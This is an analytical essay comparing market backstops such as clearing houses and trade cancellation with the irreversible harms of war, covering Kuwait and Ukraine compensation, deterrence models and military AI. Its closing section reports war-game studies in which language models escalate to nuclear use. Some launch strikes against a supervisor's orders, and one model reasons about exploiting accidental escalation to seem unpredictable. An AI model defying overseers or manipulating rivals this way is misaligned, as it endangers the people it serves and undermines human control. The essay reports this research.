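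All the awards in this injury and death category totaled $13.4 million. By comparison, the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation won $14.7 billion for lost oil production and sales, according to The New Arab's *UN panel pays $600M to Kuwait oil firm for invasion by Iraq*. That is more than a quarter of all the money awarded. The law can price oil fairly accurately, but the $2,500 awarded for the death of a parent is a token amount.

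The long wait also reduced the value of the awards, because the commission paid no interest. If a company had invested $100 in 1991 at 3 per cent a year instead of losing it, it would have had about $250 by 2022. A payment of $100 in 2022 would have covered only two-fifths of that amount.

Even the commission found it hard to reverse its own mistakes. It discovered that it had awarded about $83 million too much, mostly because of duplicate claims, and asked governments to recover the money from the recipients. Most governments had little success, largely because so much time had passed. The commission deducted some of the money from later payments to governments and wrote off $30 million.

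Some of the physical damage remained after the commission finished its work. It awarded $5.3 billion for environmental harm, mostly to clean and restore land and coast. Several of these projects were unfinished when it made its last payment.

Later Iraqi governments also had to keep paying after Saddam Hussein, who had ordered the invasion, fell in 2003, although the Security Council cut the share of oil revenue taken to 5 per cent. With Kuwait's support, Iraq suspended its payments from late 2014 while it fought the Islamic State group, and it resumed them in 2018. By the end, many of the Iraqis whose oil revenue funded the payments had been born after the invasion, whereas members of a clearing house accept the risk of covering another member's default when they join.

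The commission called its work unprecedented. The achievement was real, but it depended on circumstances that seldom occur together. Iraq had lost the war and formally accepted liability, and no permanent member of the Security Council protected it. Iraq also earned most of its income from oil exports, which the UN could tax at the source.

### Ukraine's claims

Ukraine is trying to build something similar without those advantages. Its supporters have planned a register to record claims, a commission to decide them and a fund to pay them.

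The Register of Damage for Ukraine has existed since 2023 and is now working at full scale. On 30 September 2026 it opened its remaining categories of claims, which range from the death of a relative to environmental damage. *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026) put the total at 210,000 claims in late November. The register checks whether a claim meets its criteria, but it cannot award money.

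That will be the job of the International Claims Commission for Ukraine, which does not yet exist. Governments began signing a convention to create it in The Hague on 16 December 2025. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) says the commission needs 25 ratifications and enough funding to start work. By the start of December 2026, it had 12 ratifications, from 11 countries and the EU, according to Ukrinform's *Генсек Ради Європи про правосуддя щодо Росії* (2026). Reports differ on how many countries have signed. Alain Berset, the head of the Council of Europe, which hosts the project, told Ukrinform that 38 had, but Ukraine's representative there had said 40 two months earlier.

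The third body, the fund, is still only a plan. When Ukrinform asked Berset how anyone would make Russia pay, he said he had no answer, but that this was no reason to put off the first step. This is sensible, since evidence disappears and witnesses die, and a claim recorded now could still succeed in 20 years. But so far the claims process has recorded Ukraine's losses without repairing any of them. ZMINA reports that Ukraine's representative said at a Council of Europe session in Strasbourg that people would not trust the process more until they saw a first real payment.

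| | Kuwait | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the claims body | The Security Council, by a binding decision | Governments that choose to join a convention |
| Position of the invading state | Defeated, and accepted liability | Undefeated, and rejects liability |
| Source of money | A share of Iraq's oil revenue | None agreed |
| Compensation paid | $52.4 billion | None |

Russia can veto any Security Council order to pay, so its frozen reserves are the obvious source of money. Ukraine's supporters have more of Russia's wealth within reach than a state's creditors usually do. But the reserves would not cover the cost of rebuilding Ukraine, which the World Bank and its partners estimated at $524 billion over ten years, counting only damage up to the end of 2024. Russia might agree to give up part of the reserves in a peace settlement, but it would probably demand something in return, such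 as an end to sanctions.

### What is strictly irreversible?

The claim that no authority can undo an act of war is strictly true of deaths and the loss of irreplaceable things. Even a world government could not reverse those losses.

For other kinds of damage, the statement is often too strong. In 1991 the Security Council had authority over Iraq and used it to make Iraq pay for part of what it had destroyed. Uganda paid under a court order. Governments have also returned money and lifted blockades when they had a reason to. But no authority can reliably order such remedies whichever state is responsible. No court or council can at present force the United States, China or Russia to pay for a war, although other governments may be able to seize property that one of them keeps abroad. Investigators similarly recovered some of the cryptocurrency that North Korea stole, because it had passed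 through businesses that were willing to cooperate.

The delays also differ only in degree, but the difference is very large. The London Metal Exchange cancelled a morning's trades about four hours after it suspended the market, before anyone had delivered nickel. Kuwait's last claimant waited until 2022. During a wait that long, businesses close and claimants die, so damage that could have been repaired at first may become permanent.

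A missile in flight is different, because governments could probably make missiles that can be destroyed after launch but have decided not to. The risk that an enemy might steal the self-destruct code is much easier to accept for a conventional missile, such as the one India fired by accident in 2022, than for a nuclear arsenal, since losing a few conventional missiles to sabotage would not leave a country defenceless.

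## Do backstops change how the players behave?

Traders know that an exchange may cancel a wild trade, and that a clearing house will pay them if the other side goes bankrupt. Governments know that nobody will do the same for them. Both act on this knowledge before anything goes wrong. If markets had never had backstops, traders would have behaved differently, and there might have been more accidents or fewer. So leaving the rescues out of the market record is not enough to show how rival states would behave.

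### Who becomes careless?

Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. A driver with full insurance, for example, may be less careful about where to park.

Market backstops mostly protect the firms that deal with a careless trader, not the trader. Knight Capital paid for almost all of its own mistake, so a firm like Knight has good reason to test its programs however well funded the clearing house is. The main exception is a loss larger than the firm's equity. HanMag's error cost more than twice its equity, and its owners could not lose more than they had invested.

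The trader's partners have more reason to relax, because they needn't ask whether the trader is sound if a clearing house will pay them whatever happens. Mayordomo and Posch, in *Does central clearing benefit risky dealers?*, found signs of this in credit default swaps, which are a kind of insurance against a borrower failing to repay. They studied the prices major dealers quoted during the day around the time central clearing first reached this market. Until then, customers had demanded better terms from a dealer that might go bankrupt. Clearing removed that penalty, and the riskier dealers began to post more competitive quotes. Their offers to sell the insurance improved more than their bids to buy it, as one would expect, since insurance is worth little if the seller fails before paying out.

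Risky dealers can trade more without trading recklessly. Clearing is supposed to let more dealers compete, and Mayordomo and Posch also found that prices became more informative. But customers' suspicion had been restraining the weaker dealers, and once clearing began, the clearing house had to restrain them by demanding enough margin. In a 2026 paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, Paddrik, Lumsdaine and Gadgil describe clearing houses' collateral requirements as stringent, but in 2018 the collateral Einar Aas had posted did not cover his losses.

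### When the clearing house gambles

A clearing house can also take risks at its members' expense. Bignon and Vuillemey's study of the 1974 Paris failure found little sign of this while sugar prices were rising. The clearing house set its initial margin according to the level and volatility of prices, and required more than London did. In the five days after it raised margins, its shares did 2.3 per cent better than expected, so its shareholders seem to have welcomed the caution.

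The clearing house's conduct changed when prices collapsed and its largest member, Nataf, came close to default. It broke its own rules by letting Nataf register new trades, and Bignon and Vuillemey also found evidence that it manipulated settlement prices. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2016), they concluded that a clearing house can fail without a long period of lax risk management beforehand.

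Bignon and Vuillemey argue that a healthy clearing house is strict because it wants to protect years of future fees. One that is nearly bankrupt has little left to protect, so it may give in to the temptation to delay.

Suppose a clearing house has $10 million of capital, and closing out a failing member today would cost $12 million. If it waits, there is an even chance that the price recovers and the loss disappears. Otherwise, the loss grows to $40 million.

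| | Close out today ($ million) | Wait, on average ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the owners | 10 | 5 |
| Loss to the other members | 2 | 15 |
| Total | 12 | 20 |

Waiting is worse overall but better for the owners, who can never lose more than their $10 million.

The evidence from one clearing house is limited, but the same temptation can arise in a government that has no backstop. A leader who expects to lose power if a war ends now may fight on in the hope that the war will start to go better, while soldiers and civilians bear most of the extra loss. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Moral hazard can therefore arise without an authority above the state, as long as the people who decide are not the ones who suffer most of the harm.

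### A backstop that drives buyers away

The power to cancel trades can make traders too cautious. In their final report on the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the CFTC and SEC said that uncertainty about which trades the exchanges would cancel could make firms less willing to trade. According to the SEC, officials agreed on the 60 per cent cut-off for cancelling trades only as the markets closed that day, more than an hour after the worst prices.

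Suppose the price of a $40 share collapses, and a trader can buy it at $15 and resell it moments later at $20. If both trades stand, the trader makes $5. If officials cancel only the purchase, the trader must replace the share at $40 and loses $20. The deal is worth doing only if the chance of cancellation is below one in five. A buyer who keeps the share risks much less, since cancellation would return the $15 and take away only the profit.

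The danger is therefore greatest for firms that resell within seconds, such as high-frequency traders. Gregg Berman, a senior adviser at the SEC, reported that 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the dollar volume in shares that day, and that their activity dropped considerably after 2:45.

But trading firms had other reasons to stop trading. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, described a summer of SEC interviews with them. Firms said that prices had moved too fast and that they had reached their own limits on risk and losses, whereas the SEC had expected to hear about the NYSE's slow-downs and the self-help rule. Firms also suspected that their data were wrong, in which case they couldn't trade, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade even if the data were right. Berman did not list cancelled trades among their main reasons.

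The futures market in Chicago also suggests that fear of cancellation was secondary. CME had fixed its no-bust range in advance, so E-mini traders could know which trades would not be cancelled. Even so, by Berman's figures, about 85 per cent of the morning's bids in the E-mini were gone by 2:40, and buyers left that market before they left the share markets. Unclear cancellation rules may have made the collapse in shares worse, but they cannot explain how the crash began.

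The hesitation was costly, whatever its cause. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 per cent in the minute before their low, and Berman was astonished that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for them at that price. The shares kept falling until they were down 36 per cent, then rose more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

A market needs buyers, so when every firm prudently steps back, the price falls further. But if a military officer doubts what the radar shows and does nothing, as Pakistan's officers did in March 2022 when they let the Indian missile fly on, the accident stays small. The flash crash is therefore a poor guide to how doubt would affect rival states, since doubt may keep the peace between them.

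### Does fear of ruin make states careful?

The hopeful view is that leaders take more care without backstops because nobody will rescue them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argued that wars would be much more frequent if they were less risky and costly, even if every state preferred the status quo. Most leaders know that a war sets off events they can neither predict nor control, so they hesitate even when victory looks likely.

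Nuclear weapons strengthen the argument because the result of a nuclear war is so easy to foresee. *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), by a group of Harvard scholars, calls this the crystal ball effect. It suggests that the emperors of 1914 would have drawn back if they could have seen the Europe of 1918. Jervis notes that most decision-makers before the First World War expected the next European war to bring few losses.

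India and Pakistan are evidence for both the effect and its limits. Although both have nuclear weapons, they attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025, but they stopped after four days.

A rival can also exploit this caution. If both sides think war is the worst possible outcome, the side that seems less willing to back down will get its way. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Jervis lists tactics such as making a commitment, appearing irrational and pretending not to understand the danger. These may work, but they also make it harder for the other side to recognise a real accident, so fear of ruin can prevent deliberate wars while encouraging behaviour that makes accidental ones more likely.

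### The reward for striking first

The gloomier view is that irreversible losses make it dangerous to wait. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) studied how each side's fear of being attacked can increase the other's. In his best-known example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because the householder looks ready to, and if the householder realises this, he has a reason to shoot first. Schelling wanted to know whether two rational players who fully understood this predicament could still end up attacking each other.

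The problem is a severe case of what Jervis and others call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave others less safe. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending, because a state that fears war then has a reason to attack first.

In the summer of 1914 the same governments faced this pressure on land but not at sea. Jervis writes that the armies believed whoever moved first could break up the other side's mobilisation and gain an irreversible advantage, so they rushed to attack. At sea, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal guns would protect a fleet in its own waters, so the navies prepared to defend themselves. The comparison is useful because the leaders and the crisis were the same, though armies and navies differ in other ways, such as that only an army could take Paris.

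A guarantee can sometimes stop a rush of this kind without making people careless. Jervis discusses a proposal from the 1970s to promise white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they left the country, which its white minority then ruled. He thought the promise would make them more likely to stay, even though it looks like an invitation to leave, because many wanted to leave only if everyone else did, and the guarantee meant that the last to go would lose little.

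### A model of acting on a warning

A small illustrative model, with invented numbers, can separate these effects. A government receives a warning of an attack, and the warning is true with probability *p*. The government loses *L* if it waits when the warning is true, and *W* if it acts when the warning is false. Otherwise it loses nothing.

On average, waiting costs *pL* and acting costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting is therefore the better choice if *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *L*). If *L* is 100 and *W* is 20, this threshold is 20/120, or about 0.17, so the government should act on a warning that has a one-in-five chance of being true. The threshold changes if some of the losses are recoverable:

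| What the government can recover | *L* | *W* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 | 0.17 |
| 90 per cent of the loss from waiting | 10 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 90 per cent of the loss from acting wrongly | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 90 per cent of both | 10 | 2 | 0.17 |

Whether a backstop makes a government slower to act on a warning depends on which losses it covers. If it covers only the damage a rival does, the government can wait until a warning is probably true. If it covers only the damage from the government's own mistaken actions, the government should act on almost any alarm. If it covers both equally well, the threshold for acting is the same as with no backstop, though any mistake does a tenth as much damage.

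The device Frankel proposed for destroying missiles in flight would mainly reduce *W*. A president who could destroy the missiles after launch would have less to fear from launching on a false warning, and so might launch sooner. The device could therefore make accidents more frequent, although it is meant to make them less harmful. In practice, *W* would fall by much less than 90 per cent, because the other country could see the missiles coming and retaliate.

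Weapons that can survive an attack reduce *L*. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence*, in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria, that submarines, mobile missiles and buried silos depend less on warning because they were designed to survive an attack rather than to be launched before it. Albert Wohlstetter had already argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that a country deters attack only if it can strike back afterwards. Such weapons are not a backstop, because they can't undo the deaths an attack causes, but they do remove one reason for haste.

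### Ellsberg's critical risk

The model is a simple relative of one that Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, presented to economists in 1960. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) compared how a government would rate three outcomes: no nuclear war, striking first and being struck first. With invented scores of 0, −20 and −120, striking when no attack is coming scores 20 lower than waiting (*W*), and waiting when one is coming scores 100 lower than striking (*L*). The government should therefore strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 0.17, a threshold Ellsberg called the critical risk. He warned that if this threshold was low, even the ambiguous signals that any warning system produces from time to time could make a strike look rational.

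He used the idea to criticise a plan to put American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The missiles would have been useful for striking first but easy to destroy in a surprise attack. They would therefore have made being struck first much worse for the Soviet Union without making striking first much worse. If the Soviet score for being struck first fell from −120 to −220, the critical risk would drop to 20/220, or 0.09, about half its previous level. Missiles meant to deter the Soviet Union would have given it a reason to attack at a lower perceived risk of being struck.

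American submarines would have had the opposite effect, because many would have survived to retaliate. If that lowered the Soviet score for striking first from −20 to −100, the critical risk would rise from 0.17 to 0.83.

The probability *p* that a warning is true depends on how often attacks happen as well as on the equipment. Suppose a system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a quiet day is one in 10,000, then 10,000 such days will bring about ten false alarms and one real one, so *p* is 0.09. In a crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in 1,000, *p* rises to about 0.5. A government with a threshold of 0.17 would ignore the alarm on a quiet day but act on it in a crisis. A government with a threshold of 0.67 would wait both times.

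American officials argued about this. In a 1979 memorandum published by the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, a lieutenant colonel on the White House national security staff, opposed launching Minuteman missiles quickly in response to electronic warnings. He thought the warning systems were not good enough. Two years later, President Reagan approved guidance that included launching on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain". Uncertainty about cancellations may have driven away useful buyers in the flash crash. Reagan's officials hoped uncertainty would deter an attacker, but it could also have given Soviet leaders more reason to worry about American false alarms.

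The simple model leaves out Schelling's main concern, that *p* depends on what the rival fears. Suppose two governments each think there is a 12 per cent chance that the other is attacking. With a threshold of 17 per cent, both wait. Then each realises that the other may strike out of fear, and raises its estimate by 6 percentage points. At 18 per cent, both have a reason to attack, though neither wanted a war. If their thresholds were 67 per cent, both would still wait. Ellsberg likewise thought this interaction mattered most when both sides' critical risks were low.

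For Jervis, the best situation is one in which a state loses little if a rival cheats it once but a great deal if cooperation breaks down. The state can then wait after an incident without much risk, and it still has a strong reason to avoid war.

### Which way does the market record mislead?

Rivals without backstops may be more careful than market accidents would lead us to expect. Traders have less reason to check whom they deal with if they expect a clearing house to pay them when the other side defaults. A government that knows nobody can restore a lost city may test its systems more thoroughly and give them less freedom.

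They may also understate it. A trading firm that switches off its programs for ten minutes usually loses only ten minutes' profit. A state whose missiles could be destroyed in that time may decide that checking a warning is too risky, and may give its systems authority to respond that no trading firm would need to give. Overstatement seems more likely for a state whose forces can survive an attack, and understatement for one whose forces cannot.

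To measure moral hazard better, researchers could study firms that trade both on stock exchanges and on cryptocurrency exchanges, which have fewer protections. If the same firm sets tighter limits on its programs where it has less protection, backstops probably do make traders less careful. Researchers could also use the 2022 rule change, which made almost all daytime trades inside the price bands final, to test whether fear of cancellation had kept buyers away. If it had, buyers should have stayed in the market longer during sharp falls after the change than in the hours when officials could still cancel trades.

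For states, researchers could study how governments handled past false alarms, and whether those with vulnerable forces came closer to acting on them. Few cases are known, and governments keep many of the records secret.

War games could supply more cases. Researchers could randomly assign players to the four rows in the table above and send them all the same mixture of true and false warnings. The most useful comparison would be between players who can recover nothing and players who can recover 90 per cent of both kinds of loss. The model gives both groups the same threshold, so any difference must come from something it omits, such as dread or haste. Market accidents probably overstate the carelessness of rivals without backstops if the unprotected players act on fewer false warnings, and probably understate it if they act on more. But losing a game does players no real harm, so the experiment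 would detect haste better than dread.

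## How far does market evidence carry over to AI systems acting for rival states?

### What people infer from the flash crash

The flash crash of 2010 was over within minutes. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that if several countries automated their defences, one error could set off attacks and counter-attacks too quickly for anyone to step in. The market recovered, but they warn that the harm from such a "flash war" could be catastrophic. They also call the crash a financial catastrophe in which a trillion dollars of stock value vanished. Most of that was a temporary paper loss, so the gap between a crash and a war is even wider than they suggest.

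Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggests that a society could hand decisions to AI gradually and still face a sudden disaster, just as trading firms automated the market over years before it collapsed in minutes. Chin notes that the crash killed no one.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, focus more on how such events build up. When AI systems adapt to one another, they can create feedback loops, and errors that would be tolerable in one system can compound across many. Hammond and colleagues want researchers to learn from the way governments regulate financial markets. But they also point out that AI systems can come into conflict even if each one does what its owner wants, because owners may want different things. The flash crash is little help with this problem, because hardly anyone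 wanted the crash, whereas two military systems could both work as intended and still fight a war.

In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that logistics slow physical war. Cyber conflict, he said, already moves at machine speed and takes place inside computers, an environment that suits AI.

### The case that the analogy is overstated

A trading program has to act quickly because the first order to arrive gets the trade. A government under nuclear attack has less to gain from speed, and the quality of its decision matters far more. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and a reply ordered after one second achieves little more than one ordered after ten minutes, as long as the forces and commanders needed to send it survive.

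An invasion is slower still, because fuel, ammunition and vehicles take just as long to arrive when a program orders them. Scharre told Rodriguez that people still steer most of the drones in Ukraine by remote control, and that the drones do not really work together. He expects large, self-coordinating swarms to take decades to change how wars are fought, partly because armed forces are slow to adopt new methods. Drones may also make surprise attacks harder. In Ukraine they can reveal troops gathering for an assault, which has helped keep the front lines static.

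If this is right, the flash crash is useful evidence only about fights whose pace depends on how quickly decisions are made. These might include short-range clashes, cyber attacks, propaganda campaigns and the use of lasers or other beam weapons. The crash would provide little evidence about a nuclear exchange or a war over territory.

The argument is persuasive about missiles and invasions, but even a war that unfolds slowly can start quickly. Since at least the 1980s, some warships have had an automatic mode for shooting down incoming missiles, because the crew would not have time to approve each shot. If two ships' systems fired at each other by mistake, a minute-long exchange might lead to a war that lasts a year. Competition could also lead more states to adopt such systems. Scharre recalled that Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would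 respond if its competitors' machines made worse but faster decisions.

The comparison with markets is closest in cyber conflict. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2014 leak revealed that America's National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind to detect and block cyber attacks by itself. Some speculated that a later version might strike back automatically. Attackers can hide their identity, so such a program might retaliate against the wrong country. An exchange, by contrast, knows which member sent each order.

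Much of the damage from cyber attacks can also be repaired. When Russian military hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, the power was back within hours. But the NotPetya attack erased data permanently. The market comparison still works best for cyber conflict, where victims can often recover, and worst for nuclear war, where they cannot.

### Dividing up the harm

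Expected harm is the average harm over all the ways events might turn out. For a series of similar accidents, it has three parts:

expected harm = number of incidents × damage per incident × share not recovered

Suppose a market has ten accidents that each do 100 units of damage, and 95 per cent of the loss is later recovered. The lasting harm is 10 × 100 × 0.05, or 50 units. If two rival states have the same ten accidents and recover nothing, the lasting harm is 1,000 units. Reducing it to 50 would require a twentieth as many accidents, or accidents a twentieth as large.

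The result is very sensitive to the recovery rate when recovery is nearly complete. If the market recovers 90 per cent instead of 95, its lasting harm doubles from 50 to 100. If the recovery rate falls from 10 per cent to 5, the harm rises only from 900 to 950.

Different backstops affect different parts of the formula. A trading halt reduces the damage per incident by stopping the accident early. Cancelling trades increases the share recovered. A clearing house mostly moves a loss from one party to another, but it can reduce the total damage by preventing one firm's failure from causing others. None of them directly changes the number of incidents, though they may change it indirectly by making traders more or less careful.

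The 95 per cent figure is illustrative, and real recovery rates vary widely. Bithumb deleted 99.7 per cent of the bitcoin it had credited by mistake, while Knight Capital recovered very little of its $460 million. But most of the money Knight lost went to other traders, whereas war often destroys what is lost, so the two are comparable only if we specify whose losses the calculation counts.

### When one failure ends the series

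The formula assumes that accidents keep happening and that people survive to add them up, but a nuclear war could end the series. If the risk of such a war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an annual risk of 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding such a war for 50 years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
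|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 99 per cent | 95 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent | 61 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 82 per cent | 36 per cent | 13 per cent |

An average can understate this kind of risk. Suppose one country loses 1 unit every year, and another has a 1 per cent chance each year of a 100-unit loss that destroys it. Over 50 years, the first country loses 50 units. The second loses about 40 on average, because it has a 39 per cent chance of losing 100 and a 61 per cent chance of losing nothing. Its average loss is lower only because the calculation includes no further losses after the country is destroyed.

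A long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems. There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for that long would still have been 46 per cent. The record is therefore compatible with a level of risk that would be alarming over a century. Stock markets provide much better evidence, because American price bands alone cause thousands of trading pauses a year and the market survives each one and can be studied afterwards.

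### Learning requires survivors

Markets became safer partly because exchanges and regulators could examine what had gone wrong in each accident and change the rules before the next one. American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of 1987. Later failures led to the American price bands, South Korea's relief scheme for large mistakes and the end of China's circuit breaker.

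Other dangerous industries have learned in the same way. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979 killed nobody and cost about $1 billion to clean up, and Scharre gives it much of the credit for later improvements in nuclear safety. But people mainly learn from an accident about the failure that just happened. The Fukushima plant in Japan was ready for an earthquake, a loss of power or a flood of up to 30 feet. In 2011 an earthquake cut off its outside power and sent a wave of more than 40 feet over its walls, disabling 12 of its 13 backup generators.

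Armed forces face further obstacles to learning. Nathan Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) considers fitting autonomous weapons with a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, that would explain their decisions. Leys sees some merit in this, but an explanation is of limited use if a malfunction has already started a war. Armies will also want to deploy their newest systems, and lessons from a clash between two older ones may not apply to their replacements.

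Rival states also lack a regulator that can make both sides apply a lesson. When the SEC approves a rule for price bands, every American trading venue has to follow it. A state that corrects a fault in its weapons cannot order its rival to do the same, and may not be able to tell whether the rival has. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare the problem of checking a rival's weapons with nuclear inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons that warheads gave off to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Researchers have no equally accepted way to measure whether an AI system is safe.

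The chance of survival depends heavily on how much governments learn. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, the chance of surviving 50 years is 61 per cent, but it rises to 82 per cent if the risk halves every ten years as governments learn from near misses. They would have to learn from false alarms and small accidents, because the disaster they most need to prevent might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

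### The Patriot shootdowns

Some of the best evidence from real weapons comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air and missile defense batteries hit two friendly planes. Scharre reconstructs both accidents.

On 24 March a Patriot battery's computer misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. A radio system that identifies friendly aircraft should have corrected the mistake, but it failed, as it had in many training exercises. The battery could not fire without human approval. Its operator trusted the computer and approved the shot, which killed the two men in the Tornado.

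After the first accident, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically, but this precaution contributed to a second accident. On 2 April another battery falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready, having forgotten or never known that it was set to fire automatically, and it fired at once. The missile hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Army investigators could not explain why the missile had flown towards that plane.

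The Patriots fired at targets on 11 occasions during the invasion, and two of these engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. The failure rate per flight was tiny. With about 60 batteries in the field, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there was one loss for every 20,500 flights. A commander deciding how far to trust a Patriot's recommendation to fire should look at the rate per engagement. But a government deciding whether to deploy thousands of such systems should also consider how many chances they will have to fail, because even a very rare failure will probably happen given enough chances.

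This resembles what happens in markets, where a program can handle millions of orders correctly before it fails. But the Patriot record is a poor guide to escalation. Britain and the US Navy were on the same side as the crews that fired and had every reason to accept that the shootings were accidents, which a rival state might not have had. The army has since corrected the faults, which it could do because the accidents were small and the victims were on its own side.

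### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system falsely reported five American nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction.

Historians can establish what Petrov did more easily than what would have happened if he had passed on the warning. Hendrycks and colleagues think a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely. Scharre says it is unclear how headquarters would have treated the warning, though relations with the United States were very tense at the time. Scharre's more cautious view seems better supported, because Petrov's superiors might have noticed the same oddity or waited for confirmation from radar.

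Petrov and the first Patriot operator were both there to check a machine, but only Petrov rejected its conclusion. He knew what a real attack would be meant to achieve, which gave him a reason for doubt that did not depend on the machine's own data. The Patriot operator had little time and belonged to a unit whose culture, according to army investigators, was to trust the system without question. Disasters can also happen when people are in charge. In its 2015 article on flash wars, Defense One mentions the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, but argues that people can stop one tragedy from growing into a larger one.

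It would be hard to test whether an AI system could do what Petrov did. Scharre told Rodriguez that developers can check a self-driving car on real roads, but they can't check a program that predicts surprise nuclear attacks in a similar way. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer system called VRYAN to look for signs of an American attack, such as hospitals stockpiling blood. Soviet spies were under pressure to supply information, so they fed it bogus reports. Market programs can also receive bad data, but other prices usually reveal the mistake within a day.

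### War games played by language models

Language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, offer a different kind of evidence because they can play out a crisis many times without hurting anyone. They also matter in their own right because AI agents are already recommending actions to commanders in battle, according to Hammond and colleagues.

Much of this research began with a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), they tested five models in a game with eight imaginary nations. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. All the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz add that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. They also report that Xu and colleagues found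 similar dangers in 12 newer models in 2025, some of which launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more elaborate game. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 matches, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They chose at the same time, so neither could simply react to the other. The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached a given level of escalation:

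| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 per cent | 64 per cent | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 per cent | 29 per cent | 7 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 per cent | 36 per cent | 14 per cent |

No model ever used any of the eight ways of making concessions on the list. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of actions. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cannot be sure that the deadline caused the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

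The game included accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. This happened at least once in 86 per cent of matches. Accidents led to both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning in one match and a large nuclear campaign in the other. A similar error earlier in a crisis, when the two sides had escalated less, would probably have done much less harm.

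Some models tried to use their own accidents to their advantage. In one game, GPT-5.2 reasoned that an unintended escalation might persuade its opponent that it was unpredictable and therefore worth fearing. A firm that sends a mistaken order to a stock exchange usually wants it cancelled, but a player in a crisis may prefer to let its rival keep believing that the act was deliberate.

These results probably overstate how aggressive the models would be in a real crisis. Every match had a winner, a player could win with a nuclear strike, and each new match began with both countries intact. This made compromise less attractive than it would be for a government that has to live with the consequences.

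A much larger study found more restraint. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, with variations, and collected about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios described a crisis or conflict, and in these the model advised a nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

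Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which lasted 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found, it would do so at least once in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games, still far below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's games. The rest of the gap may come from an opponent that fights back, the deadlines or the different model versions.

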